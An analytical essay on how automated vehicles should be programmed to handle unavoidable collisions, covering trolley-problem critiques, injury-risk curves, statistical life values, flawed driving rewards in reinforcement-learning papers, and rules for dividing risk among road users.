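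A car does not need to detect that a death is unavoidable if designers use one objective for all driving, in which each possible collision counts in proportion to its probability. A 5% chance of a crash then changes the plan a little and a 90% chance changes it a lot, with no threshold in between. This seems better than a separate emergency mode, but designers must still decide which outcomes are worse, because the objective needs a penalty for every kind of collision.

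### Whether trolley cases mislead designers

The trolley and tunnel problems leave out all of this uncertainty, and several researchers think designers should therefore pay them much less attention. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) bases this objection on how a planner works. She expects automated vehicles to use partially observable Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models for choosing a series of actions when sensors give incomplete information. The program keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities as observations arrive, and chooses actions according to their expected reward over time. Roff argues that such a vehicle never faces a single choice between certain outcomes.

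Roff also points out that a learning system would have to train on hundreds or thousands of simulated dilemmas, with rewards that already reflect the right answer: "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." This is a strong point, but it applies to any reward function for fatal situations, whether or not its designers have considered trolley problems. Uncertainty doesn't remove the conflict either, since a planner may have to compare a 60% chance of killing a cyclist with a 40% chance of killing its passenger. Roff says only that real driving will "rarely" present a true dilemma, and she wants engineers to be open about the values in their objectives.

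Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, argue that the trolley problem is set up to be unsolvable and diverts attention from practical decisions, such as whether to fit a cheaper sensor that makes the car's decisions worse. They also doubt that a car could reliably distinguish between kinds of people, as some versions assume, and say that using the distinction to choose a victim would conflict with human-rights law. De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, consider such dilemmas too contrived to guide engineering or policy. A follow-up by De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, proposes testing common sense instead.

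Goodall also criticises the trolley problem, which he considers "fairly straight-forward" compared with real driving. He later turned from dilemmas to risk management, which treats a car as continually dividing risk among road users, even in ordinary driving. For example, a car that crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the risk to its passengers and any oncoming traffic. On this view, ethical decisions are common even if fatal dilemmas are very rare.

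*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) extends this idea to pedestrian crossings and left turns, and also questions whether trolley cases are technically possible. A trolley case requires an unavoidable collision and a car that can still choose whom to harm. If the collision is unavoidable because the car's systems have failed, the car has probably lost the ability to choose. If a pedestrian steps in front of a working car at low speed, the car has time to choose, but its passenger would probably survive if it swerved into a wall. At high speed, hitting the wall might kill the passenger, but the car probably has no time to swerve.

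The motorcycle results fit this argument, since a collision became certain only when almost no time was left. But both conditions can hold when several vehicles are involved, because the vehicle that cannot stop may not be the one with a choice. According to Goodall, a loaded articulated lorry takes eight seconds to stop from 100 km/h and a car takes three. If a car brakes fully with such a lorry one second behind it, and the lorry starts braking at the same moment, the lorry will hit the car at about 60 km/h. With a stationary queue ahead and no free lane, the car may have no safe option, even though its brakes and steering work and it has about three seconds to use them. Himmelreich seems right to present the argument as a worry rather than a proof.

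Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives the most detailed defence of the thought experiments. He argues that they would be relevant even if the situations they describe never happened. The ideal gas law helps physicists understand real gases even though no gas is ideal, and philosophers can similarly use an artificial case to isolate one feature of an action and see whether it affects what is permissible.

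In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If an automated car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill the motorcyclist but save the pedestrians. An objective that only minimised deaths would make the car accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and concludes that harm cannot be the only thing that matters. It may also matter whether the car does the harm or merely allows it. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could reject the intuition that braking is permissible.

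Keeling's reply to the objection about uncertainty is that it confuses two parts of a decision. In standard decision theory, the car chooses the action with the highest value of

cr(ω₁)u(x₁) + cr(ω₂)u(x₂) + …

where cr(ω) is the probability that the car assigns to a possible state of the world, x is the outcome of the action in that state, and u(x) is how good that outcome is. Trolley cases do not help with the probabilities, but they can help designers decide what u should measure.

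In the example of the three braking cars, the choice of manoeuvre depends on both the probability that a collision is inevitable and the harm assigned to each outcome. Suppose that car 2 calculates a 79% probability that a collision is inevitable. Using invented harm values, aiming for the narrow gap between its neighbours has a harm of 5 if a collision is inevitable and 0 otherwise, while braking hard has a harm of 4 in either case. The expected harm is 3.95 for the gap and 4 for hard braking, so the car aims for the gap. If the designers give more weight to one neighbour and the 5 becomes a 6, the expected harm of aiming for the gap rises to 4.74 and the car brakes hard, even though the probability of an inevitable collision is still 79%.

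Keeling does accept one objection as decisive, against algorithms that take a trolley case as input. Some philosophers have proposed such algorithms, including one that compares everyone's chances of survival under each action. But a real car may not even have a count of the people involved, let alone their chances of survival, and such rules do not fit the way engineers normally build the software. Keeling therefore recommends using trolley cases to work out what makes an action right, and leaving engineers, philosophers and others to reflect the answer in the design. He also responds to Himmelreich's claim that society needs a political compromise rather than a moral answer, arguing that public acceptance is necessary but that a widely accepted rule could still be immoral.

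The critics show that a trolley case is a poor model of what a controller calculates, but Keeling shows that it can still reveal a fault in an objective. How much attention such cases deserve compared with everyday risks remains open. Nyholm (2023) notes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers still disagree about whether the comparison with the trolley problem is useful.

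### What real crashes can show

Goodall gives several reasons to expect that automated vehicles will continue to crash. Hardware fails, software has bugs, and sensors misclassify objects. A perfect vehicle would still share the road with unpredictable human drivers. Even if every new car sold in the United States were automated, replacing 90% of the fleet would take 30 years. Without any human drivers, vehicles would still encounter animals, pedestrians and cyclists. Using figures from around 2000, Goodall links 256,000 US crashes to animals, 73,000 to pedestrians and 51,000 to cyclists.

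We can conclude from these numbers that crashes will happen, but not how often a car will have to choose between victims. Such a choice requires an unavoidable crash, at least two manoeuvres the car can still carry out, and a different person at risk in each. Himmelreich doesn't accept rarity alone as a reason to dismiss these situations, because even very rare ones will eventually occur and the software will do something when they do. Rarity does affect how much designers should sacrifice in ordinary driving to prepare for them.

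Three well-known crashes show problems that the thought experiments leave out. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo robotaxi, and one person died. The robotaxi was stationary in a queue, so it had hardly any manoeuvres to choose from.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 s before the impact, but that the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 s before the impact, then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. The designers had also decided that the car should not brake fully if doing so could not prevent the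 collision. This rule for unavoidable collisions was a bad one, because a slower impact is less likely to kill.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which braked but still hit her. The Cruise car's software then misidentified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries. As in Tempe, the main failure was that the software did not recognise what was happening. Public accounts of the three crashes do not describe software choosing one victim over another.

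A longer record without such a choice would still be weak evidence that it is rare enough to ignore. If a fleet drove 200 million km without a single case, the true rate could still be as high as one case per 67 million km, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Goodall reports that Americans drive 4.8 trillion km a year, so that rate would mean 72,000 cases annually, more than twice the 30,000 or so annual US road deaths that Roff cites.

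Crash reports also omit much of the information needed to identify a choice. US regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and these reports include speeds, movements before the crash and injuries, but not the manoeuvres that the planner rejected. A car might brake hard, be hit from behind and appear to have had no alternative, even though its software had compared braking with a collision ahead. Near misses may not appear at all. Investigators can simulate a crash, as Savino and colleagues did, to find out whether another manoeuvre would have avoided it. But they would need the planner's log, with the probability and penalty it assigned to each option, to find out why the car did not choose that manoeuvre.

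## Turning injury and death into a number

To penalise a manoeuvre that ends in a collision, a planner needs an estimate of how badly the collision would hurt each person. Most designs predict the impact, convert it into a probability of injury, and multiply that by the probability of the collision. Physics determines much of this estimate, but designers still have to decide which injuries count and how to weigh a death against the car's other objectives.

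### From an impact to an injury

The usual link between an impact and an injury is delta-v, a vehicle's change in speed during the collision. For two vehicles that stay together after the impact, delta-v equals the harm measure that Sidorenko and colleagues used, which is the closing speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of the combined mass.

If a 1,000 kg car and a 3,000 kg van collide head-on at a closing speed of 131 km/h, the car's speed changes by 98 km/h and the van's by 33 km/h.

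To get from delta-v to an injury, researchers collect crashes in which they know both and fit a logistic curve:

P(injury) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × delta-v))

The constants a and b come from the data. The curve stays near zero at low speeds, climbs steeply, and levels off near 1. Wang (2022) published such curves for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, in *MAIS(05/08) injury probability curves as functions of delta V*. MAIS is a medical scale from 1 (minor injury) to 5 (life-threatening injury), and a MAIS 3+ curve gives the probability of an injury of grade 3 or worse.

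*Rib Cortical Bone Fracture Risk as a Function of Age* gives a value that is easy to work with. On a curve estimated from US crash records, a 30-year-old in a frontal crash has a 50% chance of breaking at least two ribs when delta-v is 98 km/h. That is the speed change of the car in the example above. If the planner puts the probability of the collision at 10%, the risk to a 30-year-old driver of that car is

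0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

The same paper simulated crashes with a computer model of the human body. The 50% point was 69 km/h under one assumption about bone strength and 60 km/h under another. A planner using either simulated curve would assign the same danger to a much milder crash than one using the curve from crash records. For a 70-year-old, the simulated 50% points were only 14 and 17 km/h below the one from crash records, so the curves also differ in how much age affects risk.

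Speed and mass alone are not enough. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) also uses the impact angle and the part of the vehicle that is hit, and *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* fits separate curves for different types of road user. The trajectory planner measures harm as the probability of a MAIS 3+ injury, which conveniently gives every collision a value between 0 and 1. But this measure puts a serious injury that heals in the same category as a death, so two collisions could both score 0.2 even if one is far more likely to kill.

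*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Burnham, 2022) describes a planner that compares harm to people inside the car with harm to people outside it. The planner predicts how far the car's structure would deform against a rigid barrier and how fast the car would hit a pedestrian. It then converts both into a single "utility cost" and steers onto the path with the lowest cost. Mechanics doesn't determine how many centimetres of crushed metal equal a given impact speed against a pedestrian, so the conversion includes a judgement about how to weigh the occupant against the pedestrian.

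The curves can also be least reliable for the most violent crashes. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) notes that, above a delta-v of 85 km/h, one published curve for injuries of any grade is inconsistent with the curves for severe injuries, and treats it as valid only below that value. Many deadly crashes involve a lower delta-v, but a planner choosing between two very violent crashes may be using its curves outside their valid range.

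Estimates of the probability of a collision are often even rougher. *BAP-SRL* (2026), which trains a controller for junctions shared with human drivers, calculates this probability from the time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Unless the estimate has been checked against real crashes, a value of 0.1 may not mean that one in ten such encounters ends in a collision.

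### What the car cannot see

A car can measure another vehicle's speed and estimate its mass reasonably well, but it usually cannot detect how many people are inside, how old they are, where they sit or whether they wear seat belts. Designers have to fill these gaps with assumptions, and a wrong assumption can reverse the ranking of two possible collisions by expected harm.

Suppose a car must hit either vehicle A or vehicle B. Its planner assumes one middle-aged, belted driver in each and estimates a 30% chance of a severe injury in A and 25% in B, so it hits B. These percentages are invented. The table adjusts the estimate for B with odds ratios from *Elderly road collision injury outcomes associated with seat positions and seatbelt use*, a study of crashes in South Korea. In that study, the odds of a severe injury were 1.564 times as high for elderly people as for middle-aged people, and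 1.117 times as high without a belt as with one.

| Who is really in B | Expected severe injuries in B | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| One middle-aged driver, belted | 0.25 | Hit B |
| One middle-aged driver, unbelted | 0.27 | Hit B |
| One elderly driver, belted | 0.34 | Hit A |
| One elderly driver, unbelted | 0.37 | Hit A |
| Two middle-aged people, belted | 0.50 | Hit A |

A second passenger matters more than anything else in this table. The belt's effect seems small on average, but it varies widely between crashes. According to *Principles and Methods for Evidence-Based Quantification*, belts make little difference in slow crashes or when a car is struck on the side where the person sits, and the most difference at moderate to higher speeds. If going without a belt multiplied the odds by more than 1.29 in this crash, the result in the second row would also reverse.

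Radio messages could supply some of the missing facts, such as the number of occupants. The risk of death also depends on who the occupants are. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* quotes figures by the crash researcher Leonard Evans for two drivers in similar circumstances: a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car with facial recognition could estimate all of this and adjust its objective. Goodall expects many people to find that disturbing, even though it would make the harm estimate more accurate.

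### Goodall's formula and its perverse results

Goodall's paper first appeared in 2014, when he knew of no published research on how a highly automated vehicle should crash. He proposed a simple objective function, which later planners elaborated:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

X is a trajectory the car could follow, x is a possible outcome of it, P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome, and s(x) is its severity. For each trajectory, the car multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the trajectory with the lowest total. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severity function the hardest part morally.

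His example is a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus swerves back in time. The bus probably won't, and the car will then hit it at an offset, which is more dangerous than a full frontal impact.

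Goodall gives no numbers, but suppose the bus has an 80% chance of staying in the wrong lane. Squeezing past then has the lower total only if the moderate crash is more than 80% as bad as the severe one. A designer who thinks mainly of the car's driver might rate the moderate crash half as bad as the severe one, and the car would then hit the bus. If the bus is full and the severity function counts everyone on board, the figures for both crashes change, and the car's choice may change too.

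Goodall then considers what happens if designers measure s in money, the most obvious unit. A car that used insurers' damage estimates would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If injury were likely, minimising harm would mean hitting the vehicle with the better safety rating, or a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, so buying protection would make a person more likely to be hit.

These results would occur even if the estimates were correct. The helmeted rider really would be less badly hurt, and a more accurate injury curve would only make the car more certain to hit that rider. A designer can leave helmets out of the formula, but the car will then sometimes hit a rider who is much less likely to survive. Goodall objects to who bears the harm, which a total does not record.

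### A finite or an infinite weight on death

An objective for driving must also compare deaths with delay, discomfort and damage. Suppose the cost of a manoeuvre is

J = W × p + c × t

where p is the probability of killing someone, t is the delay in seconds, and W and c are weights. If W is finite, the car will accept a higher p whenever the time it saves is worth more than the added risk. Raising W makes this rarer, but some delay will always be long enough, or some added risk small enough, to tip the balance.

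An infinite W avoids that trade, but every trip carries some risk of killing someone, so every trip has an infinite cost and only staying parked has a finite one. Goodall finds the same problem in Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. A car that obeyed it might never shift into gear, because leaving the driveway carries some risk. An infinite weight also fails in a fatal multi-vehicle situation, because a manoeuvre with a 10% chance of killing someone and one with a 60% chance both have infinite cost, so the planner cannot rank them. Designers could make the car minimise the probability of death first and consider delay only to break ties, but exact ties are very rare, so in ordinary traffic the car would crawl or stay parked.

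That leaves a finite weight, and governments already use one. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

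With this weight, the car does leave the garage. Goodall estimates that human drivers have about one fatal crash per 105 million km, so at one death per crash the risk costs about 13.5 cents per kilometre. A 10 km trip is then worth making if its value exceeds its other costs by more than $1.35. The Department also sets a value for travel time, as its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* explains. At an illustrative $20 an hour, a minute is worth 33 cents, and to save that minute the car would accept an added chance of killing someone of up to 1 in 43 million.

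Few people would object to that, since human drivers take larger risks to save a minute. But the same weight is much harder to accept in an emergency. Each percentage point added to the probability of a death counts as $142,000. A car with this objective would therefore pass closer to a cyclist, raising the chance of killing her from 5% to 6%, rather than hit a lorry and destroy goods worth $200,000.

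Critics dispute that a value measured for small risks can settle a choice between identified people. Someone who pays $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk could not pay $7.1 million to avoid a 50% risk, and no payment would compensate most people for certain death. The valuation also assumes that people buy safety for themselves, whereas the cyclist has no say and gets nothing in return. The Department's figure has also risen from $9.1 million in 2012 to follow prices and real incomes. Tying the value to a country's wealth makes sense for deciding how much to spend on crash barriers but is an odd basis for deciding how close to pass a cyclist.

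A defender of the weight can answer that designers set it years before any crash, when nobody knows who the victims will be, so to the designers all lives are statistical.

This is a good answer for everyday risks, since the same people gain and lose over thousands of trips. It is weaker in a collision, where the software adds several percentage points to the risk faced by one particular person in front of the car.

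Assigning different values to different groups of people causes further disputes. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult figure for children. In a comment cited in a Federal Register notice (2026), the economist W. Kip Viscusi said there was "no sound rationale" for this approach.

### Harms that have no common unit

Some philosophers doubt that a single number can represent such choices. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. His test is to improve one option slightly. If the improved option is still not better than the other, the two were not equal, because any improvement to one of two equal options would make it the better one.

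Suppose one manoeuvre has a 30% chance of killing a driver and another has a 30% chance of paralysing two passengers for life. Someone might judge that neither is better. If the first probability fell to 29.9%, the first manoeuvre would be better than it was, but the same person might still not call it better than the second. A cost function cannot represent this judgement. It gives each manoeuvre a number, so neither is better only if their numbers are equal, and lowering the chance of death by even a tenth of a percentage point then makes the first manoeuvre better.

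Ruth Chang agrees that such options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, but in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she argues that they are still comparable because they can be "on a par", a fourth way two things can compare. She also argues that things can be compared without a common unit. We can know that a probable death is worse than a scratched door without an exchange rate between lives and paintwork. On this view, designers can rank many outcomes with confidence, and the difficulty is limited to harms of similar gravity, such as the death and the two paralyses.

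A sceptic may reply that one of the manoeuvres is better and the person cannot tell which. Either way, the car must act. Chang has argued that a person who faces options on a par can settle the matter by committing to one. That seems reasonable for someone choosing between two careers, but designers who commit to one manoeuvre do so on behalf of strangers. When small changes to a weight reverse the car's choice between two grave harms, the extra decimal places in the score are not evidence that one manoeuvre is better.

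### What crash rate a reward would accept

People can check whether a weight is absurd without agreeing on the right one. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the check.

Their method compares three drives. In one, the car reaches its destination. In another, it drives well until it crashes halfway. In the last, it stays parked. Nearly everyone would rank these in the order success, parked, crash. The researchers then looked for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked receive the same score:

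G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a drive. The higher this p, the more safety the reward demands.

Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for progress over a 10 km trip, subtracts 10 for a collision, and gives a parked car nothing. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 10 = 40, which is more than it would score by staying parked. If the collision penalty is 150 instead, the crash scores −100, and driving and parking have the same average score when half of all trips end in a crash. The car then completes one 10 km trip for every 5 km trip that ends in a crash, so driving still scores higher than parking if the car covers more than 15 km per collision.

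Seven of the nine published rewards gave the crash a higher score than the parked car. Neither of the other two demanded much safety. Knox and colleagues compared all nine with rough estimates of crash rates for US drivers, including a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, and none required the car to be safer than that teenager. The most cautious reward would still have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

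Designers have a practical reason to set low penalties for crashes. A controller crashes constantly early in training, and with a realistic penalty it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a better controller, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They criticise leaving the low training penalty in place as if it described the goal.

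All eight of the research teams that explained how they chose their numbers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This can work for the situations that the team tested, but it provides little evidence about situations in which the controller has to choose between collisions. In 13 of the 19 papers, the designers rewarded habits of good driving instead of results. One design penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

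Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the objective in money, using the value of a statistical life for deaths. This would have prevented the worst errors they found, because a potentially fatal collision could no longer count about as much as a short delay. The objections to using that value to choose between victims would remain.

### Whether later rewards do better

Rewards published in 2026 have improved in some ways. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Lifshits, Bilik and Katz (2026) trained controllers for a simulated junction with five vehicles. Each controlled vehicle gains 50 points for crossing, loses 300 for a collision and loses 5 for each one-second step in which neither happens, up to a limit of 50 s. The paper sets the collision penalty at 300 so that it always exceeds the accumulated penalty for delay, and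 calls this order of priorities "safety first".

This reward passes the test that seven of the nine earlier ones failed, because a vehicle that stops safely and waits until the 50 s limit scores −250, while one that crashes after four seconds scores about −315. But an average crossing takes 7.8 s and scores about 16. By Knox and colleagues' method, ignoring any discount on later rewards, a vehicle would score higher on average by crossing than by waiting until the limit unless its chance of crashing exceeded 80%. For a saving of ten seconds, the threshold is about 15%. The finite penalty of 300 discourages collisions but does not give safety strict priority.

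The trained system had no collisions in 100 test runs, so the reward worked for its purpose. The researchers had checked that every scenario had at least one collision-free solution. That is sensible for studying coordination, but it means the tests never forced the controller to choose between two crashes. The reward would have given it little guidance in such a choice, because a vehicle loses 300 points whether it brushes another at walking pace or hits it at 20 m/s.

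Other recent papers treat collisions just as coarsely. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), two vehicles move on a grid, and the penalty for hitting an obstacle is 100, the same as for hitting the other vehicle. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) sets its weights by "preliminary empirical tuning", with priority for safety, which is the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found everywhere. *BAP-SRL* does include the harm of a collision, but it adds a separate collision penalty and a separate safety cost based on the same risk. Knox and colleagues warn that such overlaps make it hard to know how heavily a collision is penalized in total.

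In *SIGN-MAPPO*, Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a reward with eight terms, including collision, progress, delay, yielding and queue length. They explain when each term applies but not how large it is, so readers cannot calculate what crash rate the reward allows. Their results allow a rough estimate of the trade between collisions and time. In simulation, 0.10% of vehicles were involved in a collision and the average crossing took 35.3 s. A competing controller had no collisions but took 52.9 s. For every 1,000 vehicles, the new controller saved almost five hours in total, and one vehicle was in a collision. The test covered about 4,050 vehicles, only four of which were in a collision, so the difference in safety could be chance. Fan and colleagues regard their controller as the more balanced of the two, and it also got more vehicles through the junction.

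### Reading the trade-off from behaviour

That estimate works backwards from a controller's behaviour to the weights it places on different outcomes. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) turns the idea into a method for people who cannot see inside the software. The method assumes that the controller's behaviour is the best possible for some set of weights, and calculates what those weights would have to be.

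His simplest case is a car that must brake or carry on when its sensors detect something that may be a pedestrian or just a bag. The software calculates a score and brakes if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more pedestrians but causes more needless braking. If the designers chose the best threshold for their own priorities, then

cost of needless braking ÷ cost of missing a pedestrian = slope × (share of pedestrians ÷ share of bags)

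The slope is how many percentage points the share of pedestrians the car brakes for would rise if the share of bags it brakes for rose by one point. Suppose one detected object in 1,000 is a pedestrian and the slope is 2. The ratio is then about 0.002, so the threshold is set as if missing a pedestrian were about 500 times as bad as braking for a bag. To estimate the slope, an observer needs test cases that record the software's input, what the car did and what it should have done. They also need the software's score for each case, because the actions alone show the results of only one threshold.

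Bontempi tested this on 20 simulated decision-makers with known cost ratios and recovered the ratios well. He then extended the method to speed, using ten simulated ways of driving 250 km in four hours. For each, he calculated how a small increase in speed would change the probability of an accident and the probability of arriving late. At a single moment,

weight on accidents ÷ weight on lateness = −(change in lateness risk) ÷ (change in accident risk)

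so a car that speeds up when this adds a lot of danger and saves little time must put a high weight on being punctual. For a whole trip, Bontempi adds up these ratios over time. His own condition for the best speed calls for the ratio of the two sums, which can give a different answer, so the figures for whole trips need some caution.

The method shows that the same software can trade danger for time differently in different traffic, which an inspection of the reward would miss. Bontempi imagines a car trained on empty desert roads in Arizona and then used in the centre of Naples. A driver in Naples who accepts its style is accepting more danger to other people for the same saving in time. Similarly, with Fan and colleagues' controller, 0.10% of vehicles in heavy traffic were in a collision, but this rose to 8.42% when most of the human drivers were aggressive and some made sudden manoeuvres,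 with no change to the policy and hardly any change in crossing time.

The main weakness of Bontempi's method is its assumption that the controller does the best it can for its weights. The two policies that Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg trained for the middle of three braking cars had the same reward, yet in one scenario each kept more distance from a different neighbour. Bontempi's method would give them different sets of weights, neither of which the designers had written. The weights implied by the car's behaviour may matter more to someone deciding whether to ride in it than the weights in its code.

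The method is harder to apply to fatal choices, because it needs many observed decisions and cars in real traffic almost never choose between two people. Testers could simulate thousands of these choices, varying the danger to each person until the car's choice changed. The danger levels at that point would show how much weight the car gives one person relative to the other, provided that the simulated injuries are realistic and the car would behave the same way on a real road.

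## Dividing harm among the people involved

Tests like these can show how much weight a car gives one person relative to another, but not how much it should give. Even if a planner estimated every risk perfectly, its designers would still need a rule for turning several people's risks into one decision.

Suppose three people are in danger and a car must choose between two manoeuvres. Manoeuvre A gives each person a 0.10 risk of death. Manoeuvre B gives the first person a risk of 0.24 and the other two a risk of 0.01 each. In a separate emergency, manoeuvre C gives each of three people a risk of 0.20, while manoeuvre D gives them risks of 0.19, 0.15 and 0.10.

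### Five rules and two emergencies

The table applies five common rules to both emergencies. R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the risks to the three people, and bold marks the manoeuvre each rule selects.

| Rule | What the car minimises or limits | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | R₁ + R₂ + R₃ | 0.30 | **0.26** | 0.60 | **0.44** |
| Least risk for the worst-off | Largest of R₁, R₂ and R₃ | **0.10** | 0.24 | 0.20 | **0.19** |
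| Equal risk | Average gap between two people's risks | **0** | 0.15 | **0** | 0.06 |
| More risk for whoever caused the danger | R₁ + (1 − r)R₂ + R₃, with r = 0.5 | **0.250** | 0.255 | 0.500 | **0.365** |
| Ceiling | No risk above 0.15 | **allowed** | barred | barred | barred |

The total is the expected number of deaths, so minimising it saves the most lives on average. That means choosing B, although the first person's risk is more than twice as high under B as under A.

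Under the worst-off rule, often called maximin, only the risk to the person in the greatest danger counts. The rule selects A, and would still do so if the risks in B were 0.101, 0 and 0, even though choosing B would then cut the expected number of deaths by two thirds.

The average gap for three people is

(|R₁ − R₂| + |R₁ − R₃| + |R₂ − R₃|) ÷ 3

and it is zero whenever everyone faces the same risk. This favours A, which seems reasonable, but it also favours C, although all three people would be safer under D. Philosophers call this levelling down. Few people would defend C, so strict equality cannot be the only rule.

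In the responsibility row, person 2 caused the danger, and r = 0.5 means the car counts only half of that person's risk. This narrowly changes the choice from B to A, because A puts more risk on person 2 than B does. At r = 0.4, the car would choose B again.

The effect of a ceiling depends just as much on its level. At 0.05 it rules out both A and B, at 0.15 it rules out B but not A, and at 0.25 it allows both. A ceiling also cannot rank manoeuvres that all exceed it, so the car needs another rule to choose between C and D.

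Designers make a moral judgement when they choose the total or worst-off rule, even though neither rule contains a number they can adjust. With the responsibility rule and the ceiling, they make part of the judgement when they set r and the maximum risk. An equality rule must be weighted against another rule to avoid choices like C.

One way to avoid both extremes is to add up the squares of everyone's risks, which selects A in one emergency and D in the other. Increasing anyone's risk makes this score worse, so the rule never raises one person's risk unless this lowers someone else's. But choosing the exponent is another judgement. With an exponent of 1 the car chooses B, and it switches to A at about 1.2.

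### A planner that combines all five

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp build all five rules into one planner. The planner generates many possible trajectories and predicts where other road users will go. For each trajectory, it calculates every road user's risk (collision probability times harm) at each moment and keeps the highest value for each road user.

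The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels. From best to worst, the levels contain trajectories that stay within the ceiling, those that exceed it, those whose planned path includes a collision, and those that the car cannot physically follow. The planner chooses from the best level that contains a trajectory, so it can still select one when every trajectory exceeds the ceiling.

While some trajectory respects the ceiling, the cost includes comfort and progress as well as risk. Once none does, the planner minimises only the risk cost:

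J = w_B × average risk + w_E × average gap + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility

Each w is a weight, and the responsibility term sums each person's risk multiplied by their r. In a fatal multi-vehicle collision, this formula alone would normally determine who faces the danger.

The greatest harm is the worst injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and the exponent γ reduces its influence. This differs from the worst-off rule in the table. If A and B could lead to equally violent collisions, the term adds the same amount to both, so it does not affect the choice.

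The planner's tests weighted the principles equally. If responsibility is left out and the collisions are assumed to be equally violent, the remaining terms give 0.10 for A and 0.24 for B, so the car chooses A. They give 0.200 for C and 0.207 for D, so the car chooses C. Averaging the principles therefore does not stop the planner from levelling down.

The published formula can give a lower total cost to a trajectory that makes someone less safe without helping anyone else. If the risk to the safest of n people rises by a small amount δ, the average risk rises by δ/n, but the average gap between people's risks falls by 2δ/n. Unless the greatest harm changes, the total cost therefore falls whenever w_E, the weight on the gap, is more than half of w_B, the weight on average risk. Designers could prevent this by making w_B at least twice as large as w_E. A car may rarely have such a trajectory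 available, but the objective should not reward it.

The responsibility term had a more serious fault. The planner can assign a responsibility value, r, to someone who breaks a traffic rule, to a heavier vehicle because it brings more danger into traffic, or to a driver who approaches another vehicle from behind. The formula in the 2022 preprint divides the total risk by the number of people but leaves the responsibility term undivided. With three people and r above one third, extra risk to the responsible person would therefore reduce this part of the cost function.

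In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) warns that a car could then deliberately endanger the person at fault. His version divides the responsibility term by the number of people too, and since r must be below 1, that person's risk always has some weight. He leaves the exact values of r for different violations to future research.

### What the planner's simulations found

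Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp compared their planner with a "selfish" one that accounted only for the risk to the automated car and a standard one that ignored risk. They tested each in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous.

Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Their planner exposed the automated car's occupants to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's occupants because they suffer more harm in a collision.

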